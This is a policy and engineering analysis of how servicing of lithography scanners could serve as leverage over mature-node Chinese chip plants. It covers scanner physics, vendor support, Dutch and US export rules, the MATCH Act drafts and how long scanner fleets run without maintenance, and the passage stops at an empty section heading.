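# Lithography machine servicing as leverage over older chip plants

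## Older chip plants, their lithography machines and the service they buy

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Every chip plant needs them, and very few companies build them. A plant that buys one usually keeps buying spare parts, software and help from engineers who know the machine from the same company for as long as it runs. The plant's owner decides what to produce, but if the plant cannot run its machines without the maker, the maker can disrupt production by withholding these supplies and services, and a government with authority over the maker can order it to do so.

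A government could use that position to cut off service and so stop or reduce a plant's output (denial). Or it could let service continue and use the access to learn what the plant makes and hold it to agreed limits (oversight). Denial makes oversight harder, because engineers who have left a plant can no longer see what happens inside it.

Older plants matter to AI governance because some proposals rely on controls built into AI chips, such as a way to check a chip's location. An older plant outside such a scheme could make chips without the controls. These chips would be slower than the best ones, but there could perhaps be many of them.

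### Mature nodes

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Mature nodes, also called the trailing edge, are the generations of about 28 nanometres and older. Chips made at these nodes go into cars, household appliances, power supplies and industrial equipment.

The number in a node's name is more a label than a measurement. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the tightest wire spacing at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, measured from the edge of one wire to the same edge of the next. It is 64 nanometres in the processes sold as 16 and 12 nanometres, and 40 nanometres in the one sold as 7. Printing these wires is therefore much easier for a scanner than the node's name suggests, which matters when judging what an old machine can be made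 to do.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A scanner is a lithography machine that projects a pattern onto a wafer one field at a time. Before the wafer reaches it, another machine coats the surface with photoresist, a film that reacts to light. (A handful of Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, and SemiAnalysis regards this as a separate source of leverage over any chip plant.) The scanner then loads the wafer onto a moving table called the stage and measures exactly where the earlier patterns lie.

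Light from a lamp or laser passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and a lens shrinks the image onto the resist. The light arrives as a narrow slit, and the mask and wafer move past it in opposite directions until it has swept one field, a rectangle that holds one or more chips. The stage then moves the wafer to the next field, and this repeats until the whole wafer is exposed. Afterwards a developer washes away part of the resist, and other machines etch or treat the silicon through the openings.

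All of that makes one layer. The transistors alone need a series of layers to separate one transistor from the next, change the electrical properties of the silicon and form the gates that switch the current. The wiring sits above the transistors in stacked levels. Each level needs one pattern for its wires and another for the vertical connections to the level below, so eight levels need sixteen more exposures. A finished chip takes dozens of exposures, so every wafer in the plant returns to the scanners many times.

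Each pattern also has to line up with the one beneath it, and overlay measures how accurately it does. Nikon's first deep ultraviolet machine, from 1988, eventually reached an overlay of 100 nanometres, according to SemiAnalysis, while a top ASML model from 2022 achieves 1.5 nanometres. A scanner that still moves and exposes wafers is useless for a given chip once its overlay has drifted beyond what that chip tolerates.

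### Which scanner for which node

The fineness of a scanner's pattern follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can collect. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Printing finer features therefore requires a shorter wavelength or a larger NA. The four families of machines used at mature nodes differ only in wavelength and NA.

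| Family | Wavelength | Largest aperture | Limit of one exposure (k1 = 0.25) | Nodes where it prints the finest layers, roughly | Established makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | about 0.65 | 140 nm | 350 nm and older | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| 248 nm (krypton fluoride) | 248 nm | 0.93 | 67 nm | 250 to 130 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| 193 nm dry (argon fluoride) | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 90 and 65 nm | ASML, Nikon |
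| 193 nm immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 45 to 28 nm, and below with repeated patterning | ASML, Nikon |

The 248 and 193 nanometre machines make up deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. Immersion scanners hold water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the numerical aperture rise above 1, while dry scanners have only air there. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which work at 13.5 nanometres, are used to make the most advanced chips, and no mature node needs them.

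Real machines come close to these limits. ASML's dry XT:1450 reached a resolution of 57 nanometres and an overlay of 7 nanometres in 2006, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *MIIT Overhypes Lithography Breakthrough*. Its successor, the XT:1460, has a coarser resolution of 65 nanometres, as Zafar notes in *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking*, but the later XT:1460K has an overlay below 5 nanometres.

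Plants use several families of lithography machine together. An immersion scanner costs close to $90 million, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, so plants prefer not to use one for coarse layers that an i-line machine can print. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, places i-line tools among the equipment for legacy chips, and they also handle undemanding layers at later nodes. This mix matters for leverage because a plant that lost only its finest scanners could not finish its usual chips, even if all its other scanners still worked.

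Immersion machines can print the features of a 28 nanometre chip in one exposure, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), so plants at the newest end of the mature range rely on them. Plants making chips at 65 nanometres and older do not need them. Many mature lines have no immersion scanner, so the public debate, which is nearly all about immersion, is of limited use for understanding those lines.

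However, a plant without immersion scanners is not necessarily limited to making old chips. In a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning, a plant prints one set of lines and then uses deposition and etching to turn each line into four. SemiAnalysis calculated that to make wires 64 nanometres apart, the spacing of a 16 nanometre process, a dry scanner would need to print lines no closer than 256 nanometres apart. A good 248 nanometre machine does that comfortably, at a k1 of 0.48. A dry 193 nanometre machine could reach the 40 nanometre spacing of a 7 nanometre process at a k1 of 0.385. The firm estimated that even doubling lithography costs would add only about 19% to the cost of a 14 nanometre wafer. These optical calculations don't establish whether the overlay of old dry machines would be good enough, and SemiAnalysis declined to say where that limit falls.

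### Who builds the machines

Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* (2025) names ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan as the only companies that can produce these machines, though SemiAnalysis reported that the Chinese firm SMEE had already shipped working i-line tools. In *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put Chinese makers' share of world lithography sales in 2025 at 0.2%. Chinese firms held 10.2% in etching and cleaning tools and 9.8% in deposition tools. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

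ASML has 98.7% of the immersion scanner market, according to ChinaTechNews. *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, who describes a 30-year career in the field, says that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's but that advanced plants still won't buy them.

The 98.7% figure does not apply to older lines, where all three companies have machines in place. A supply chain executive told Nikkei Asia that most Chinese production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines, even if they are older models. A government that wanted to use servicing as leverage over mature plants would therefore need cooperation from the Japanese government as well as the Dutch, and for i-line and 248 nanometre machines it would need two separate Japanese companies to take part.

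### What vendor support consists of

Vendor support begins with scheduled maintenance, which involves cleaning and calibrating the machines and replacing parts that wear out. SemiAnalysis states that DUV machines need regular servicing with replacement parts from ASML, Nikon or Canon. How long each part lasts varies widely and has to be established from engineering evidence.

Plants also need spare modules, which are whole assemblies such as a laser, a stage or part of the optics. The machine's maker often buys these from other firms. Zeiss of Germany is ASML's exclusive partner for advanced optics, and the light sources come from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. Anyone trying to supply spares in place of ASML would also need substitutes for such firms.

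The machine also runs on the maker's software, which needs updates and corrections, and licence keys can switch particular functions on or off. In remote diagnosis, the maker's specialists read a machine's data from elsewhere and work out what has gone wrong. @lithos_graphein claims that the scanners generate data that even the plants running them cannot see. If so, a plant repairing a machine on its own would lack some of the evidence, and the maker would know things about the plant's work that the plant's own government might not. The claim comes from one pseudonymous author who is campaigning against a servicing ban, so it needs support from other sources before anyone relies heavily on it.

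The last part of the service is the field engineers, some of whom work full time at a large customer's site. Their knowledge is hard to replace because it is split among specialists. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. He was talking about the development of EUV machines. Older scanners are simpler but combine the same disciplines.

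These items do not give a government equal leverage. A plant can stockpile spare parts before a ban, but it cannot have a fault diagnosed before it happens. Export rules also differ by item. The Dutch foreign ministry has said that some parts of lithography machines need no export authorisation, as Tom's Hardware reported in *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*.

### What customers pay for it

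Makers call the machines already in customers' plants their installed base. ASML (2026) reported installed-base sales of €2.762 billion for the second quarter of 2026, out of total sales of €9.326 billion. Installed-base sales rose to €3.289 billion in the third quarter, a little over 28% of the €11.662 billion total, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal.

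These sums overstate what older chip plants pay for the servicing they depend on. ASML defines the category as service plus "field options", which include upgrades to machines that already work. A plant can forgo these upgrades and carry on as before, but they have been driving the growth. Fouquet said that this part of the business had been surprisingly strong in the third quarter, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026), and 金融界 cites demand for productivity upgrades. The figures also cover EUV machines and customers worldwide, and ASML's results give no separate amount for mature nodes or for China.

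China's part in ASML's business is better documented on the sales side. China bought 41% of ASML's systems in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). ASML expects about 20% for 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The drop is smaller than it looks, because the 20% is a share of total sales, including service, and that total has grown. On ASML's October forecast of €44 to 45 billion, 20% is roughly €9 billion, about what China spent on ASML's machines in 2024. 宁's *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (2026) quoted ASML's finance chief in July as saying that the added Chinese demand came mainly from domestic makers of logic chips.

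*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that state-owned enterprises supplied most of the revenue that ASML and other toolmakers earned in China in 2024. Withholding service from a state-owned plant means acting against a government that may be willing to run the plant at a loss.

### How many machines China has

The most detailed count, published in October 2026, comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants all exports of immersion scanners to China to end. CTS gave its analysis to the magazine Tom's Hardware. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported 343 immersion scanners, 270 of them able to make 7 nanometre chips. WinFuture adds that the 343 machines were delivered since 2012 and that the 270 are all one ASML model, the NXT:1980i, which has a resolution of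 38 nanometres and an overlay of 2.5 nanometres. It also lists 22 of the newer NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i, which leaves about 45 machines whose models it does not name.

Two thirds of the NXT:1980i fleet is nearly new. CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion, though WinFuture cautions that this can't be checked against ASML's published figures. @lithos_graphein puts the number in operation at 350, and *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, refers to several hundred DUV machines. These figures are in the same range as the CTS estimate but don't strongly confirm it, since all of them may come from the same sales data.

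WinFuture notes that outsiders cannot tell how many of the more capable scanners that were delivered still run, and some may be in storage or used for parts.

The larger gap in the data on older plants is the number of dry machines, for which there are only hints and no comparable public count. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, alone had more than a hundred DUV machines, dry and immersion together, and named over a dozen other Chinese companies that had them. Nikkei Asia reports that China bought €8.92 billion worth of tools from ASML in 2024. At about €65 million each, the average price implied by the CTS estimate, 90 NXT:1980i scanners would account for some €5.8 billion, leaving around €3 billion for everything else. Some of that went on other immersion models, but dry scanners are much cheaper, so even part of it would buy many. This estimate is rough and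 leaves out Nikon and Canon machines, as well as any that reached China second-hand or long ago.

The counts also do not show what each machine is printing. An NXT:1980i that could make 7 nanometre chips may be used for 28 nanometre car parts, and its owner can reassign it. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could reach well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres just by regrouping the DUV machines it already had, and said that Western governments did not know which nodes those machines were serving. The machine makers' engineers are in a better position to know, because they visit the plants and read the machines' data.

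## What export rules say about servicing

Export law deals mainly with things that cross a border, but only part of a repair does. When an ASML engineer fixes a scanner in a Chinese plant, the spare part may arrive by air freight and the software over a network, but the work takes place on site. A government needs a separate legal power to control each of the parts, the software and the labor. Current rules cover some of these for some machines and do not apply to most mature lines, though a bill before the US Congress would change that.

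### How a government can reach a repair

The oldest method is to license goods. A government that controls a type of machine can also control the parts made for it, and the maker must then apply for permission before shipping a replacement. The same system covers software and "technology", which means drawings, manuals and know-how. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which governs items with both civilian and military uses, counts maintenance, repair and overhaul as part of the "use" of a machine. A rule that controls technology for the use of a scanner therefore also controls instructions for repairing it.

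Labour is harder to control than parts, software or documents. The EU regulation has an article on technical assistance, but it concerns weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, not ordinary repairs at a chip plant. A Dutch engineer who flies to China without any controlled part, software or document may not need a licence. American law can go further by forbidding "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) to support a given activity abroad, even if no American goods, software or technology are supplied.

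The United States also claims authority over goods that never enter the country. Under its foreign direct product rule, a part made in Europe can fall under American controls if American software or technology was used to make it or the factory equipment that produced it. A foreign machine bound for China also normally comes under American rules if controlled American components make up more than a quarter of its value, and Washington can lower that threshold to zero. Washington has more direct authority over ASML's light sources because Cymer, which makes them, is an American company.

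General Prohibition 10 of the US Export Administration Regulations also forbids anyone to service an item covered by the regulations if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If a reseller diverted a controlled scanner to a forbidden plant, each later repair could be a new violation. The provision is of little use against ordinary mature lines because most of their machines arrived legally.

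### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad American rule on support for Chinese chip plants. It required US persons to get a licence to ship or service equipment for a Chinese plant that made advanced chips, even foreign equipment that American rules did not otherwise cover. "Advanced" meant logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, and the denser kinds of memory. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop supporting customers in China.

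A 28 nanometre line is well outside those thresholds. But BIS applies the test to the building where production takes place, so a mature line also loses the support of US persons if it shares a building with a 14 nanometre line. It keeps that support if the 14 nanometre line is in the building next door.

BIS narrowed the rule a year later by exempting individual US persons who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer employed by ASML or Nikon can therefore work in China if the other rules allow it. The restriction still applies to Americans who work for Chinese companies, including any that offer substitute service.

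SMIC faces a separate, older restriction. In December 2020 the United States put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send American-controlled items without a licence. For SMIC, BIS presumes it will deny licences only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres and finer, and it reviews other applications case by case. Suppliers therefore need a licence to send American parts for SMIC's older lines, but they can get one.

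### Dutch licences and the dispute over renewing them

The Netherlands began requiring licences to export some DUV machines on 1 September 2023. Its national rule first covered the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners, along with related software and technology. In September 2024 the government added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which American rules already controlled. One of these two models makes up most of China's known immersion fleet.

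Both governments identify these machines by resolution and overlay. The resolution threshold is 45 nanometres, calculated with the Rayleigh formula at a k1 of 0.25. Immersion scanners resolve finer features than that, but no dry DUV or i-line machine does. The Dutch rule can reach a plant making 28 nanometre chips on an NXT:1980i, but not one making 90 nanometre chips on dry scanners. Japan has required export licences for immersion scanners and other chipmaking tools since July 2023.

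By early 2024 the United States wanted tighter limits on servicing. In March Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the United States was working with allies to decide which servicing mattered, and suggested that it would not pursue components that Chinese companies could repair themselves. In April, Reuters reported that he was travelling to the Netherlands to ask the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing some equipment in China. The request focused on advanced production.

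Bloomberg reported on 29 August 2024 that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences for service and spare parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. Dutch licensing rules allow this without a new law. In a 2025 reply to journalists, published by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, the foreign ministry described two types of licence. For an individual licence, the exporter must state the product, its value, the user and the intended use in advance. A global licence covers a series of products for several users, which suits spare parts because nobody can predict which ones will be needed. It lasts one year, and the exporter must apply again when the year ends or when shipments reach the value stated on the licence. The government therefore has at least one chance a year to refuse, and it could in principle ration parts by setting a low value.

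No general stop to servicing followed. In June 2026, van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* described ASML's immersion exports to China as only partially restricted and the American bill as restricting servicing "further". That November, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, still opposed the bill, partly because it would cut off service to machines in Chinese factories (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). So ASML evidently kept servicing a good part of its Chinese fleet, though the government may have refused licences for particular plants without announcing it.

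### The American rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of foreign-made chipmaking equipment. One part covers equipment bound for China or other restricted countries, and another covers equipment for certain companies on the Entity List, including parts of SMIC. Both exempt equipment exported from a list of allied countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan. The rule therefore leaves export controls on Dutch and Japanese scanners to those countries' governments, and mainly affects tools from countries not on the list.

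In the same rule, BIS stated that it treats a software key like the software or hardware it unlocks. A supplier may therefore need a licence to renew a key for equipment that was legal to export when it shipped, for instance because the customer has since been added to the Entity List. This doesn't affect plants with permanent keys, which need no renewal, and it matters to ASML's customers mainly where the software or machine is subject to American rules.

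BIS also added warning signs that exporters must look for, including a request to maintain equipment that someone has altered for more advanced production since its export. This adds a small element of oversight to rules otherwise designed for denial, because an engineer who notices such changes in the plant has a legal reason to stop and ask about them.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

The MATCH Act would remove much of this patchwork. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026. It defines servicing to cover nearly everything a maker does for a machine after delivery, in person or remotely, including installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training,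 process adjustments and the transfer of good maintenance practice. The bill's export controls cover spare parts.

The bill has two controls, one on machines and one on plants. The machine control applies throughout China and the other "countries of concern", which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would require a licence to export or service covered equipment, and under a policy of denial officials would refuse applications as a rule. Covered equipment includes all immersion DUV scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The control would therefore reach the older immersion models that present rules leave out, and any Chinese-owned 28 or 45 nanometre line that uses one.

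The bill's restrictions could extend to dry scanners. It generally covers types of equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Chinese companies sell so little lithography equipment that American officials would find it hard to argue that China makes 248 nanometre or dry 193 nanometre scanners at that level. However, the bill names only immersion machines as a minimum, and the Commerce and State departments would decide whether other scanners qualify, in coordination with the Energy and Defence departments.

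The second control would apply to whole plants. It would cover any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, and any plant that certain companies own or control, or have ever owned or controlled. The operative clause names Huawei and Hua Hong, brings in SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC by reference to a 2022 law, and extends to Chinese toolmakers and to many affiliates and partners of all these firms. At such plants the controls would cover every "applicable item", which includes foreign goods with any controlled American content and foreign goods containing chips presumed to depend on American technology. Almost any modern scanner would qualify, including a Canon i-line machine.

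Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes this as a move from controls on individual plants to controls on companies and their affiliations. The change is large for mature nodes. The clearest case is Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, which makes many mature-node products such as power chips and microcontrollers. Rules with a 16 or 14 nanometre threshold don't cover mature-node lines. The April text would deny service to all of Hua Hong's lines, regardless of what they make or who built their scanners.

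Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own to their companies, through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting American components that the machines need. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking concrete steps. The law would expire after five years.

### The version offered for the defence bill

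The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In June Baumgartner offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the definition of servicing word for word but changes what happens to an application.

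The June text sets a presumption of denial for exports, though an applicant can try to show why officials should make an exception. It requires a licence for servicing but states no presumption. Officials would have to certify to Congress each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", but the text does not make clear whether this means the standard for exports or one standard for American and allied applicants.

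Even on the milder reading, a plant could get an engineer but no parts. If allies failed to act, the June text would have the United States prohibit the export of all applicable items to key plants but only require a licence for the labour. An engineer licensed to recalibrate a stage could do little if the stage needed a new motor.

The licensing approach allows more oversight than a policy of denial, because engineers could keep visiting the plant and a licence can carry conditions.

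The June text also covers different plants. It no longer names Hua Hong and Huawei or includes the long chain of affiliates and past owners. It covers Chinese toolmakers, plants that make advanced chips, and facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that American controls already restricted on 1 January 2026. SMIC's mature plants probably count, since the company is on the Entity List. A Hua Hong plant making only older chips would fall outside the plant-based control. The countrywide control would still require a licence to service its immersion scanners, because the June text appears to include all immersion machines through a cross-reference to the American control list. The plant's dry scanners would be affected only if officials found they met the bill's test for "key chokepoint" equipment.

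The June text gives allies 240 days and allows an extension of up to 60. If the president signed that version on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 28 August 2027, or on 27 October with the full extension. Under the April version, signed the same day, it would fall on 30 May. Plants could use the time to build up stocks, so both texts require officials to report on efforts to prevent stockpiling.

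Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Senate's own bill, *To provide for export restrictions on certain semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2026), on 13 April. His office's announcement, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), lists closing "servicing and entity-specific loopholes" among the bill's purposes. An anonymous website, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, counts five Chinese companies named in the Senate text and fifteen in the House text. The House figure is right, but ten of the fifteen are toolmakers named only in a non-binding preamble. In May, the Dutch government said the bill included a presumption of denial for servicing licences, so the drafts in circulation have ranged from near-certain refusal to no stated presumption.

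### Where the bill stands

The House passed its defence bill in July 2026 on a mainly party-line vote while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The firmer reports that the MATCH Act would be added to a defence bill concern the Senate's version. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Banks, cited several unnamed sources who expected the Act to be in the manager's amendment, a package of additions that the bill's sponsors put together.

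Supporters of the MATCH Act kept lobbying for it. In August, American Compass, a conservative think tank, and two allied groups wrote to House leaders asking them to keep the act and two other chip bills in the final text. Semafor, which first published the letter, reported that the White House opposed the bills. On 26 November, lawmakers were still trying to attach the act to the defence bill, which Congress was expected to take up in December. The act was still a proposal in early December.

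The final wording will matter as much as whether the bill passes. Press accounts commonly describe the act as a ban on servicing, which fits the April text well but the June text less well, especially for a company like Hua Hong.

### The Dutch legal position

The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides Dutch export rules. In written answers to parliament on 12 May, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the government considers each country responsible for its own export law (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). Dutch policy rests on the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, from which the government derives three principles: controls are neutral between countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and export control is not an export ban. A standing policy of refusing service to China would conflict with all three. Licensing servicing case by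 case would be consistent with them, and the Netherlands could tighten those licences on its own, since the minister also called national security decisive.

Hoogeveen, the member of parliament who put the questions, had asked whether a servicing ban would amount to forced breach of contract. The minister did not answer directly, saying that the effect would depend on the detailed American rules and any exceptions. In further answers on 15 June (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026), Sjoerdsma said that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign laws, but did not name any. The best-known is the EU's blocking statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to comply with certain listed foreign laws. It would apply to the MATCH Act only if the EU added the act to that list.

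According to Sjoerdsma, a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign organisations that help carry out another country's extraterritorial laws, and Beijing has announced a list of such organisations. ASML could therefore face American penalties for servicing a plant and Chinese penalties for refusing.

The Dutch government took a harder tone in the autumn. In November it told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The government was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass,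 though Sjoerdsma did not consider its passage certain. A week later the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

Sjoerdsma's warning about losing all business in China is plausible if the April text is read broadly, because it covers named companies and their partners and might extend to dry scanners. Under the June text, ASML could still sell dry scanners to many mature plants and service them, unless officials classed those machines as chokepoints.

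The table sets out what each rule or draft covers and which mature lines it reaches.

| Rule or draft | Machines | Plants | Type of service | Mature lines reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, October 2022, narrowed in 2023 | Any, including foreign-made | Chinese plants making advanced chips | Support by US persons, except individuals working for US or listed allied companies | Only those sharing a building with advanced production |
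| Dutch licensing, 2023 and 2024 | NXT:2000i and later; NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024 | Any needing an export licence, judged case by case | Software, technology and some parts | Lines using those immersion scanners |
| US rule, December 2024 | Foreign-made equipment tied to US technology, with exemptions for Dutch and Japanese exports | Plants in restricted countries; certain listed companies | Controlled equipment, parts and software, including keys | Some lines at listed companies, but little effect on Dutch or Japanese scanners |
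| MATCH Act, House text of April 2026 | All immersion scanners; nearly any machine at covered plants | Advanced plants; all plants of SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC, and many affiliates | All servicing, in person or remote, with a policy of denial | Every line at the named companies; other Chinese-owned lines using immersion |
| MATCH Act, House amendment of June 2026 | Apparently all immersion scanners; nearly any machine at key plants | Advanced plants; already restricted facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | All servicing, by licence, with no stated presumption of denial | Probably SMIC's older lines; Hua Hong's where they use immersion |

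## Engineering evidence: how long a scanner fleet runs without its maker

A servicing ban doesn't stop working scanners immediately. How soon it hurts the plant depends on which parts fail, how often, and whether the plant has replacements and people who can fit them. Public data on these factors are decent for light sources but thin for nearly everything else, so any estimate of how many years a fleet would last is partly guesswork.

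### Light sources

Argon fluoride scanners, both dry and immersion, get their 193 nanometre light from an excimer laser. Electricity discharges between two electrodes in a chamber of gas thousands of times a second, and each discharge produces a pulse of light. The discharges and the fluorine in the gas slowly wear away the electrodes. A line-narrowing module behind the chamber uses prisms and a grating to remove all but a narrow band of wavelengths, because the projection lens cannot focus a wider range. The light degrades the module's optics. The 248 nanometre machines work the same way, with krypton instead of argon.

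Makers rate these parts in pulses. Cymer (2017) gave the service interval of its immersion light sources as 30 billion pulses, which meant a visit every seven to eight months at a high-volume plant. A redesigned chamber, which Toshiba Memory helped test, raised the interval to 40 billion. The older figures imply that a busy scanner fires about 48 billion pulses a year, so with the new chamber, visits would be roughly ten months apart.

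Cymer's Japanese rival Gigaphoton makes lasers with parts rated to last longer. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) lists lifetimes for the GT65A of 70 billion pulses for the chamber and 110 billion for the line-narrowing module, both up from 60 billion. At 48 billion pulses a year, the chamber lasts about a year and a half and the module a little over two years.

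These ratings are planning figures, and many parts outlive them. Customers bought more than 400 of Cymer's longer-life upgrades for existing lasers within a year, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML subsidiary extends lifetime of optics inside giant lithography tools*, and most of the upgraded lasers ran past their target interval. A worn chamber needs more voltage and fresher gas to produce the same energy, and its pulses become less even. The exposure dose then varies, and more wafers fail inspection, before the laser stops working.

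A plant with trained laser technicians and a stock of new chambers could probably replace a laser chamber itself. Making or rebuilding one is much harder. Cymer's redesign relied on new materials in the chamber and on special coatings and high-purity materials for the optics.

The i-line machines avoid all this because they use a mercury lamp. Changing a lamp is routine work for a plant's own staff.

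### Stages, pumps and sensors

Other parts fail more or less at random. The wafer stage accelerates and stops many times for every wafer, and its motors, cables and position sensors can fail at any age. The pumps and valves that keep the machine cool and clean can too.

Makers do not publish failure rates for these parts. The closest substitute is a model in *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy* (2023), by Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues at ASML and Eindhoven University of Technology. The model gives each part the same small chance of failing in every period, regardless of its age. The researchers tested it on a real ASML component but disclosed only normalised values, so the actual failure rate is not public.

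Chipmakers often prefer to pay the maker for maintenance because downtime is expensive. An hour costs an average of €72,000, and a plant can need up to 27 days to recover from a single day's stoppage because the rest of the line queues behind the scanners. But this commercial preference is little evidence of what a plant's own engineers could manage if the only alternative were no service at all.

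How far a plant could get without the maker depends on the part. A pump is a fairly standard industrial product. A new stage has small errors of its own, and before the machine can align a wafer, someone has to measure them and load corrections using the maker's calibration software and special tools.

The maker also has a logistics network that no single plant can copy. ASML changed how it plans spare parts and service tools in 2020, which cut extremely long stoppages at its customers by 20% worldwide, with an estimated benefit to the industry of €1.5 billion a year, according to *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022). Even with the maker's full support, a machine could stand idle for a long time. ASML's *Customer support* puts the company's support staff at around 10,000 and describes predictive methods for catching faults before they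 stop a machine. A plant on its own would catch fewer faults early and lose more time to each.

### Lenses, alignment and overlay

The projection lens almost never breaks, but its optical performance drifts. Years of 193 nanometre light slightly change the density of the glass, contamination reduces how much light the lens transmits, and the elements shift by tiny amounts. Engineers measure the resulting distortions and correct them by moving lens elements and adjusting the stage. No chip plant can grind a replacement for a Zeiss lens, but with good care the optics may well last for decades.

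Overlay gets worse if nobody recalibrates the machine. A common rule of thumb allows an overlay error of about a fifth of the width of the finest lines. The NXT:1980i has an overlay of 2.5 nanometres when properly maintained. It could print a 28 nanometre process, whose finest wires are about 45 nanometres wide, with an error of up to 9 nanometres. For a 7 nanometre process with wires 20 nanometres wide, the limit is 4 nanometres, and printing one layer in several exposures tightens it further.

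Older lines have even more room for error. The dry XT:1450 has an overlay error of 7 nanometres, and features 90 nanometres wide tolerate about 18 nanometres, so the error could more than double before the plant had to stop using the machine for that layer. Kotasthane (2026), in *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal*, writes that chipmaking tools "degrade rapidly without constant maintenance", but offers no engineering evidence. The claim is plausible for overlay at 7 nanometres, but at 90 nanometres the same drift could go unnoticed in the finished chips for a long time.

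A plant can move a drifting scanner from its finest layers to coarser ones, or sell it to a line making older chips. Some mature plants could therefore gain machines as advanced plants lose the ability to keep them calibrated.

### Computers and software

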